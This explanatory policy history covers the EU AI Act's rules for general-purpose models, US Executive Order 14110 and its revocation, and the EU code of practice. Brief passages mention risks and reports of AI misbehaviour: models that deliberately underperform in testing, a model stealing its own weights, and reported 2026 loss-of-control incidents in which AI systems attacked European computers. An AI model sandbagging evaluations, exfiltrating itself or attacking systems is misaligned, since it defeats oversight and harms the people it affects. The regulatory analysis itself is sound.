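The Spanish presidency offered a compromise on 28 November. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) set out a separate track with two levels, one for all general-purpose models and a stricter one for those with "systemic risk". It proposed binding duties, backed by codes of practice, instead of the self-regulation that the three governments wanted. The presidency promised member states "only very limited obligations". It also proposed an AI Office within the Commission, because national authorities were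 used to checking products and could hardly each supervise the same few laboratories.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on this structure late on 8 December 2023, a little over a year after ChatGPT's launch, but changed some details. For instance, the November draft required developers to run standardised evaluations of all general-purpose models, while the final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk.

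### What developers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the duties for all general-purpose models. A developer has to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
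- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the first two of these duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from models with an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* mentions lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models as examples. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate others. Under *Article 55*, developers of these models have four further duties:

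- evaluation, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously;
- assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, including those that arise while the model is still in development;
- tracking serious incidents and reporting them without undue delay to the AI Office;
- adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. Laboratories plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before the model exists.

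All these duties apply whatever people use the model for, in addition to the rules for the original tiers. If the company in the example builds its CV tool on somebody else's model, the tool is still high-risk and the company still goes through all six steps, but the model's developer now has to tell the company how the model works. Most of the duties are short and general. "Adequate" cybersecurity, for example, could mean many things, and the negotiators left the details to the code of practice.

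### The original timetable

Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Its duties were to start in stages, with "a full roll-out by 2 August 2027" (European Commission, 2025).

| Date in the Act as adopted | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The prohibitions, and a duty on companies to ensure that staff understand the AI they use |
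| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models, and the rules on supervisory bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | The duties for listed high-risk uses such as CV screening, the transparency duties, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties for high-risk AI in products that already need outside inspection |

The 2021 draft centred on high-risk systems and had no rules for general-purpose models. In the original timetable, however, the rules for those models applied a year before the high-risk rules, which the EU later postponed. The general-purpose rules applied sooner partly because they were lighter and concerned few companies. They were also hard to enforce for the first year. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a copy of the adopted timetable clause, excludes the article on fines for these developers from the rules that started in August 2025.

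### Did the tiers fail?

One reading of this history is that the tiers failed their first test. Within nineteen months of a proposal that the Commission called future-proof, the tiers could barely classify the most important AI product in the world. Emborg wrote in Verfassungsblog, days after the December deal, that this gap had "haunted" the last weeks of negotiation.

The Commission also could not close the gap with its updating powers. It could add new high-risk uses and update the list of programming techniques that helped to define AI. The drafters assumed that change would come as new techniques or new uses of the familiar kind, but a delegated act could not address a product with no particular intended use. GPT-3 was already available, so the drafters could have considered such products, but their theory of where AI's risks come from left out this source of risk.

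Defenders of the Act can reply that lawmakers adapted it to a new technology in about a year while keeping the parts that still worked. The risk tiers still classify the uses they were meant for. If software unfairly rejects an applicant, the harm is the same whether the software runs on a language model or something simpler, and the same rules cover both. On this view, negotiators saw that the draft lacked rules for general-purpose models and added them, as a long legislative process is meant to allow.

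The dates support only part of this defence. Negotiators reached a political agreement a year after ChatGPT's launch, but developers' duties began 32 months after the launch, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year after that. Counting from ChatGPT also makes the negotiators look faster than they were, because the Council had been working on the problem since 2021. Counted from then, the repair took two years, and in the first year the Council's text moved from a complete exemption to a promise that the Commission would write rules later. The negotiators also reached agreement quickly partly because they settled very little and left much of the content to the code of practice.

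The result is mixed across the three senses of keeping pace. No AI Act rule was in force when hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots. The fit between the rules and the technology improved a great deal between 2021 and 2023, mainly because the definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models at any given time. Europe's quickest response to events came from outside the AI Act. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, using privacy law that the EU had adopted in 2016. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The authority could act only on matters covered by privacy law, but it didn't need a definition of a general-purpose model to do so.

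### If ChatGPT had come a year after adoption

The defence of the Act depends on luck, because ChatGPT appeared while legislators could still amend the text. If the EU had adopted the Commission's 2021 draft in mid-2024 and ChatGPT had launched in mid-2025, OpenAI would have had to do little more than tell users that they were talking to a machine. The EU's treaties allow delegated acts to change only "non-essential elements" of a law. Adding a new class of regulated model with its own duties would hardly have qualified, so the Commission would have needed a new law.

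If the Commission had taken a year to prepare a proposal, Parliament and Council had taken 18 months to agree on it, and developers had then been given a year to comply, as they actually were, duties would have begun roughly 42 months after the launch, only ten months later than they did. If the negotiations had taken 39 months, as they did for the AI Act, the total would have been about 63 months, more than two and a half years later than what happened. The shorter estimate is plausible because the EU amended the Act in under a year when it postponed the high-risk rules, though it is easier to agree on a delay than on new duties.

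The Commission's draft is also the harshest starting point for this exercise. Without ChatGPT, the final law would more likely have resembled the Council's text, which the ambassadors had approved before the launch. The Commission would then have had 18 months from entry into force to write its implementing act. If ChatGPT had arrived a year into that period, officials would have had six months left to take account of it. They could have dealt with a chatbot that employers use to rank applicants, but could have done little about one that helps to design a weapon, because the Council's text covered general-purpose systems only through the list of high-risk uses.

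The Act will already be in force the next time AI develops in an unexpected way. The Commission can now change the compute threshold and the contents of the technical documentation by delegated act, and developers and experts can revise the code of practice. If a new kind of system requires a duty that the Act doesn't contain, Parliament and the Council will have to legislate again.

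## Executive Order 14110 and its revocation, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. ChatGPT had been out for eleven months, and EU negotiators were still arguing about general-purpose models, 39 days before they reached a political agreement on the AI Act. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI and was not close to passing one, so Biden had to use the powers he already had.

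### What a president can do without Congress

A president can tell federal departments what to study, what to buy and how to use AI in their own work. The president can impose a new duty on a private company only by telling an agency to use a power that Congress has already granted by statute.

The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the Court ruled against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. The government conceded that it had not met the conditions of the laws that did allow some seizures. One of those laws was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden used for a much milder purpose in Executive Order 14110 in 2023.

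Courts can also strike down a rule that an agency writes on a president's instructions if the rule goes beyond the statute that authorizes it. The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the requirement that judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. That matters for AI because agencies mostly have to rely on laws that Congress wrote before the technology existed. The need for a statute also explains why President Donald Trump's December 2025 order could direct government lawyers to sue states over their AI laws but could not cancel those laws.

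A later president can revoke an executive order without a court ruling, a vote, public notice or stated reasons. A final rule is harder to remove because the agency normally has to go through rulemaking again. A president who wants an instruction to outlast his presidency therefore needs an agency to turn it into a final rule.

An executive order doesn't bind everyone, even within the government. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined "agency" to exclude independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Biden could only "encourage" to act. Orders also usually contain a clause that denies outsiders any right to enforce them in court. Trump's order of 23 January 2025, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, has one. Nobody outside the government could sue under Biden's order if an agency missed a deadline.

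### 150 tasks with deadlines

Biden gave work to more than twenty federal agencies, with deadlines of 30 to 365 days, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) divided the order into 150 separate requirements. They included:

- within 90 days, the Commerce Department was to make developers report on their largest models;
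- within 150 days, the Treasury was to publish advice for banks on the cybersecurity risks of AI;
- within 180 days, the Department of Homeland Security was to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- within 270 days, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within Commerce, was to issue guidelines for testing models.

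HAI and its Stanford colleagues checked agencies' progress on the order after 90 and 180 days. Both times, the White House said that agencies had completed everything due. The researchers looked for public evidence other than the White House's fact sheets, and HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* reports the 180-day results.

| Check | Requirements due | Confirmed complete | In progress | Not confirmed |
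|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) | 8 (38%) | 2 (10%) |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) | 11 (16%) | 9 (13%) |

After six months, agencies had completed 54 of the order's 150 tasks, some of which were not yet due, and had started another 25. The final total is unknown. According to its tracker, Stanford HAI last updated the results on 18 June 2024 and closed the project after the revocation.

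The confirmed figures probably undercount completed tasks, since an agency may have finished one without publishing anything, sometimes for good security reasons. But they also slightly overstate the order's effect, because they count documents produced and appointments made, whether or not anything changed as a result. Most of the early tasks were reports, plans and guidelines, which an agency can finish in six months because they don't require notice-and-comment rulemaking.

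### The demand on developers

Only one part of the order was binding on developers. Biden directed the Commerce Department to require any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" to report to the government. The term meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, such as by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners also had to report very large computing clusters.

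A developer had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how it kept them secure;
- the results of adversarial ("red-team") tests, and what the company had done about them.

Until NIST published its testing guidelines, the last item had to cover any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself.

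The Defense Production Act allows the president to collect information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. A 2012 executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also controls exports.

BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that AI models fell under a law about defence production because makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the strongest models to stay competitive. The government therefore needs to know which companies can build such models and whether the models are reliable and secure enough for defence work. To prepare, it also needs to know whether an adversary could use a model to make weapons.

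The point about supply is ordinary, and BIS surveys other industries for similar reasons. The biological tests are harder to fit under the Act, because whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a pathogen has little to do with whether the armed forces can buy what they need. BIS could answer that the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, but no court ruled on this before the revocation. Even on the most generous reading, the power BIS was using let it ask developers questions but not make them fix a model or hold it back.

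Biden relied on another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to regulate cloud companies. He gave Commerce 90 days to propose regulations under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models. He set no deadline for the final regulations.

### A survey and an unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey came only 14 months after ChatGPT's launch, and 18 months before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began. During those 18 months, the United States had done more than the EU to make laboratories disclose their safety tests, even though it had no AI law.

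A survey describes a single moment, however, and BIS wanted regular reports. For those it started an ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking.

| Step | Date | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Biden signs the order | 30 October 2023 | 0 |
| BIS sends the survey | 26 January 2024 | 88 |
| BIS publishes its proposed rule | 11 September 2024 | 317 |
| Public comments close | 11 October 2024 | 347 |
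| Trump revokes the order | 20 January 2025 | 448 |

BIS took more than ten months to publish a draft rule and never finalized it. The order was revoked 131 days after the draft was published. The rules GAO studied took an average of 20 months to go from draft to final, and at that pace BIS would have finished in May 2026.

Biden signed the order with less than 15 months left in his term, so an average rulemaking would have run past the inauguration even if BIS had published its draft the same day. BIS could have had time to finish the rule if Biden had served a second term or his successor had agreed with him.

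Under the proposed rule, a company would email BIS every quarter about any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify anything still unclear. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

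Commerce said the rule would "help us keep pace with new developments in AI technology", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. Its design gave it a reasonable chance of doing so. Six months' notice is longer than the usual gap between flagship models, and BIS could add questions about new dangers without writing another rule. Biden had also told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. The order counted only clusters in a single data centre, and BIS's draft already extended this to machines spread over several sites with fast enough connections between them.

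The reporting burden on companies was small. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all large, and to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, the work of two or three full-time employees. Security was a more serious concern. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", since a spy who got into its files could learn what several laboratories planned to train and how they guarded their models.

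On 12 September 2024, the day after BIS published the draft rule, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Curl and Rozenshtein describe o1 as a sudden and significant leap in mathematics, where earlier models had been poor. On 20 January 2025, the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. The American rule would not have applied to DeepSeek's work in China. METR's estimated growth rate for models since 2023 implies that the length of task the best models could finish grew about tenfold between the order and its revocation.

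### What revocation did

Within hours of taking office, Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 orders and presidential memoranda. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) and told his advisers to review all agency actions taken under the old order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American "global AI dominance", as far as the law allowed.

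Trump needed the second order because revoking an order doesn't cancel what agencies have already done under it. A guideline, contract or final rule stays in place until someone withdraws or ends it. The reporting rule was still a draft, so Commerce could stop working on it without having to repeal anything.

Revoking the order did not change the Defense Production Act. Trump cancelled an instruction to use the Act, and any president could give a similar instruction and have a survey out within three months. That depends on Congress, which put an expiry date on most of the Act's powers and has had to renew them many times since 1950.

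### The AI diffusion rule

Biden's government made a second attempt at a lasting rule in its final week. On 15 January 2025, BIS published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required licences to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions, and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies would have had fairly free access, and most other countries would have faced limits on how many chips they could import. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights. AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* describes it as an attempt to balance national security against the economic interests of chipmakers and other countries.

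The AI diffusion rule had a much stronger legal basis than the reporting rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress expressly authorised licences for exports of technology. BIS could also issue it as an interim final rule, so it was in force before Biden left office. But companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, nearly four months into the next presidency.

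On 13 May, two days before that date, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. The complaint about the tiers was fair, because an ally placed in the second tier has a reason to look for another supplier.

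The diffusion rule remained law, however, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have reported its decision to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules before they take effect. Commerce replied that it had only begun to rescind the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepts this answer for the planned repeal, but concludes that the blanket policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit. GAO published the decision a year after the announcement, and GAO cannot force an agency to enforce a rule.

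Replacing the rule was also slow. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* that Commerce sent other agencies a draft rule on global access to chips in late February 2026 and withdrew it in March without giving a reason. Meanwhile, exporters were unsure which older duties still applied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* describes how BIS, responding to questions from companies, confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it still enforced a licence requirement from November 2023.

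Commerce did not formally repeal most of the diffusion rule until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal removed the control on model weights but kept a few parts of the rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing. Commerce had stopped enforcing the rule in a day, but the formal repeal took 18 months. During that time, a company that read the regulations would have found duties that officials had promised not to enforce but could in principle have started enforcing again.

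### What survived

The most important part of the government's AI work to survive the revocation was its testing institute. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, just after Biden signed the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had it focus more on national security and working with industry.

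Biden's order had given NIST many tasks but had not created the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. NIST also has a separate legal basis for this work, because the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs it to develop standards for AI. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, and the companies could continue them under any president. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and did not include every frontier developer.

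None of this required Lutnick to keep the institute. Biden had also told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board, a committee of outside experts, under a power in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one. Both bodies had a statutory basis, but the new administration had a use only for the institute.

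Much of the guidance survived because it was voluntary, so there was little reason to withdraw it. NIST published its guide to the risks of generative AI on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order, and developers can still follow it. Contracted work also continued. In March 2025, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published the study of AI and biosecurity that Biden had told the Pentagon to commission.

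The rules for the government's own use of AI changed more. Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and GAO reports that the office issued two new ones. Earlier statutes, including the AI in Government Act of 2020, require the office to guide agencies on AI, so it could not easily have withdrawn the old memoranda without replacing them, and part of Biden's policy outlasted his order. The new memoranda loosened some duties but kept the chief AI officers that Biden had told agencies to appoint.

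### Fast orders and lasting statutes

Executive orders are fast when they direct work inside the government or rely on powers that an agency can use immediately. Biden's order produced dozens of documents in six months and a mandatory survey in 88 days. But when BIS needed a rule, the order gave it no special advantage, and the draft alone took longer than some legislatures need to pass a law.

The diffusion rule complicates the claim about statutes, because it rested on a solid one and the government still abandoned it within four months. That statute, the Export Control Reform Act, remained in force, but it only allowed Commerce to require licences for these chips and did not oblige it to. A statute preserves a duty across presidencies only if it imposes that duty, and even then agencies may neglect it. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* summarises a December 2022 study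 that found agencies had implemented the AI in Government Act and two orders from Trump's first term weakly and inconsistently.

Biden's reporting requirement did well in the first two senses of keeping pace while it lasted. It was in place before any known catastrophe from frontier AI, and its questions about weapons, hacking and self-copying still fit the models of 2026. It did worse as a means of response, because the government could learn from a developer that a model was dangerous but would have needed some other power to act.

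Biden's defenders say no statute was available, in reply to critics who fault him for choosing an order instead. Congress did pass a narrow AI law in 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, posted without the subject's consent. It passed nothing comparable to the order's reporting requirement. In October 2023, Biden's choice was between an order that the next president could revoke and no federal requirements for frontier developers.

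Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026, nearly two years after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. That is some evidence against the view that the order had taken pressure off Congress by making the problem look dealt with, though the view could still be right. Trump did sign an order of his own in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service found that some of its tasks resembled those in the order he had revoked.

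## The EU writes a code of practice, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are short and general, and Article 56 leaves the detail to a code of practice. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) explains that developers can meet the duties by different technical means, on which the code gives guidance.

The advantage of a code is that experts can rewrite it in months when evaluators find a better way to test for dangerous abilities, whereas Parliament and the Council might take years to amend the Act. But the code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Following it brings no presumption of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a developer that followed it broke the law.

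Legislators meant the code to fill the gap until Europe had a harmonised standard for these models, which the Commission had not yet requested when the code came out. They also let the Commission write common rules itself if there was no adequate code by August 2025, which gave developers good reason to help with the code.

### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code. Most worked at universities or think tanks outside the EU. The chairs for safety and security included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

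Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. By the end of the drafting, the European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. No national regulators contributed, because none was operating yet.

| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments, measures and performance indicators |
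| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments, 16 of them only for systemic-risk models |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last with 10 commitments |

The Act's deadline for the code was 2 May 2025. The experts finished it ten weeks late, 23 days before the developers' duties began. On 1 August, the day before those duties began, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate.

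The Commission reduced the effect of the delay by promising not to penalise signatories that were still implementing the code in the first year, provided they acted in good faith. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply with the rules.

Even with the delay, the experts worked quickly, going from a first draft to a final text in just under eight months. The US rules that GAO studied took about 20 months on average, but unlike the code, those rules were binding on companies.

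### Who wanted what changed

Critics objected that the drafts demanded too much or too little. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the first draft introduced obligations that were not in the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. A legal critique in Verfassungsblog in April 2025 argued that the third draft still went beyond the Act, and that the Commission would exceed its powers by approving it unchanged.

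Civil society groups thought the third draft had already conceded too much. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the human rights organisation WITNESS, lists its main complaints: a move away from outside evaluation as the default, too narrow a definition of systemic risk, and weaker protection of rights.

Both camps could claim gains in the final code. It has no formal performance indicators, although the Commission judged its reporting commitments adequate for now, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 to 10, but this doesn't necessarily mean that content was cut, since drafters can merge commitments. The code makes outside evaluation the default, with two exceptions, but it lists discrimination and privacy only as examples for developers to consider when they look for systemic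 risks.

It is hard to tell which changes lobbying caused. The chairs signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

### From a planned model to an incident report

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code's longest part, sets out what a signatory does with a systemic-risk model. The signatory first writes a framework for managing the model's risks, which it has to finish within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The framework includes the signatory's estimate of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, which gives the AI Office some warning.

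The developer must then consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of the public or of important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, drawing on research, past incidents and what it knows about similar models. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

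The developer then analyses the risks by testing the model, including with open-ended tests meant to find unexpected behaviour, and estimating how likely and how severe each harm is. Testers have to try to bring out the model's full abilities and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They also need enough time, and under the code at least 20 business days is suitable in most cases. That is a large part of the time between flagship models, which can be two and a half months.

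Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model that counts as safe under the code, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

For that decision, the company defines tiers of risk in advance, based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities the model does not yet have. The company explains which risks it would accept and why, adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. But each company decides for itself what is acceptable, so two developers could test equally capable models, get the same results, reach different decisions and both comply with the code.

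If the risk is too high, the developer has to reduce it and repeat the assessment. It could filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted users. It might also have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Security measures protect the model's weights against theft by outsiders, employees and the model itself.

The developer must send the AI Office a report on all this by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Because the deadline depends on release, a developer can use a new model internally for months before the AI Office sees a report. The developer still has to assess risks during that time, but no one outside the company necessarily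 checks its assessments.

The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

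### What can change without a new text

The four compulsory risks and the reporting deadlines stay fixed until somebody revises the code, but most of the methods must change as research advances. Signatories promise "state-of-the-art" evaluations and risk estimates, and the code defines that term as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. If researchers publish a much better test for biological risk, a developer can't keep using the old one just because it was good enough in 2025. METR also reads the term as a duty to exceed best practice.

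A developer may also replace most of the code's listed security measures with others that achieve the same objective, and the code encourages new approaches that are at least as safe and more efficient. Some duties lapse as the technology advances. For example, the code requires no special security for a model once anyone can download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

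This flexibility leaves much open to legal dispute. "Best practice" means what developers of systemic-risk models accept as best, and the chairs expected that group to include only 5 to 15 companies. "State of the art" is a stricter test because it includes outside research, but someone still has to decide when a new method is ready for use. A cautious company may immediately adopt a method that a rival considers unproven.

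The code's fixed requirements can also become outdated. It requires every developer to guard against outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. As AI gets better at hacking, the same money will buy a stronger attack. This is a minimum, since developers must also consider other likely attackers, but a company that did no more would be preparing only for what such a team could do in 2025.

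### Signatures and refusals

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI had announced on 31 July that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI must therefore find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

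Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, but still not Meta or any Chinese developer.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under the Act, but the European Commission expects it to report what it has done instead and explain why that is enough, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing its measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it fines a developer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

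Meta can therefore refuse to sign the code but can't ignore it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta kept selling its products in Europe without signing. Still, the Commission now compares every provider against a text that neither Parliament nor the Council voted on, which gives the Verfassungsblog critique some weight even though the code is formally voluntary.

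### A review every two years

The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. At METR's estimated rate for models since 2023, the length of the tasks that the best models can finish grows nearly 50-fold in two years. The chairs proposed a similar review schedule, but also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

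By early December 2026, 17 months after publication, the AI Office had not revised the code. The Office can clarify the text without revising it, and under the chapter's own rules of interpretation, signatories are to read it in line with the Office's guidance. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a long report on a single commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. The report turns one of that commitment's measures into a detailed checklist, because that measure most needed clarification.

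The AI Office can't impose a new version of the code. It has to invite the signatories to sign again, and they can withdraw at any time. Some of the companies the code was written for might reject a much stricter version. The Commission would then have to persuade them, rely on the Act's general duties or write binding common rules.

So far the code has aged better than expected. In 2025 the experts made loss of control and cyberattacks compulsory subjects of assessment. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 described loss-of-control incidents that year in which AI systems attacked European computer systems. The code already covered such incidents but did not prevent these. Its incident reports can help the AI Office respond, but any power to order changes comes from the Act.

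### Should companies help to write their own rules?

In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants submitted written comments and joined large online meetings where few people could speak. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) criticised the Commission in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* for giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the code, according to the newspaper Dawn.

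The best defence of the arrangement is that nobody else knew enough. Testing frontier models for dangerous abilities is new, and many of the people who do it work for the companies. The chairs praised the AI Office's staff but warned that there were too few of them and that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. A regulator working alone would have had to guess or wait until it had hired experts, and the duties were going to apply in August 2025 either way.

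Companies also had less control over the code than they have over many technical standards. European standards bodies seek consensus, so a determined objector has a good chance of delaying a text. The code's chairs could overrule participants, and sometimes did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the safety chapter set a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices", which suggests that the companies did not simply write it themselves.

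This is a convincing case for consulting developers, and for consulting them more closely than other groups on technical questions. It is a weaker case for giving them special access at the end. By then the chairs had reviewed hundreds of comments over three public drafts, and a company in a private meeting was more likely to be bargaining over the text than explaining how its models work.

The companies have more influence once the code is in use, because each developer chooses its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests and reports the results to the AI Office. The open letter's signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including how much compute a developer used and what its evaluations found. Without that capacity, even a code written without industry involvement would depend largely on the companies' word.

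## US states legislate and Washington tries to stop them, 2024 to 2026

While experts in Brussels were drafting the code of practice, legislators in California and New York were writing laws for many of the same companies. California's law took just under a year from introduction to application, compared with more than four years for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

| Bill | Introduced | Governor's decision | Main duties apply |
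|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never |
| SB 53 (California) | 7 January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### From veto to law in California

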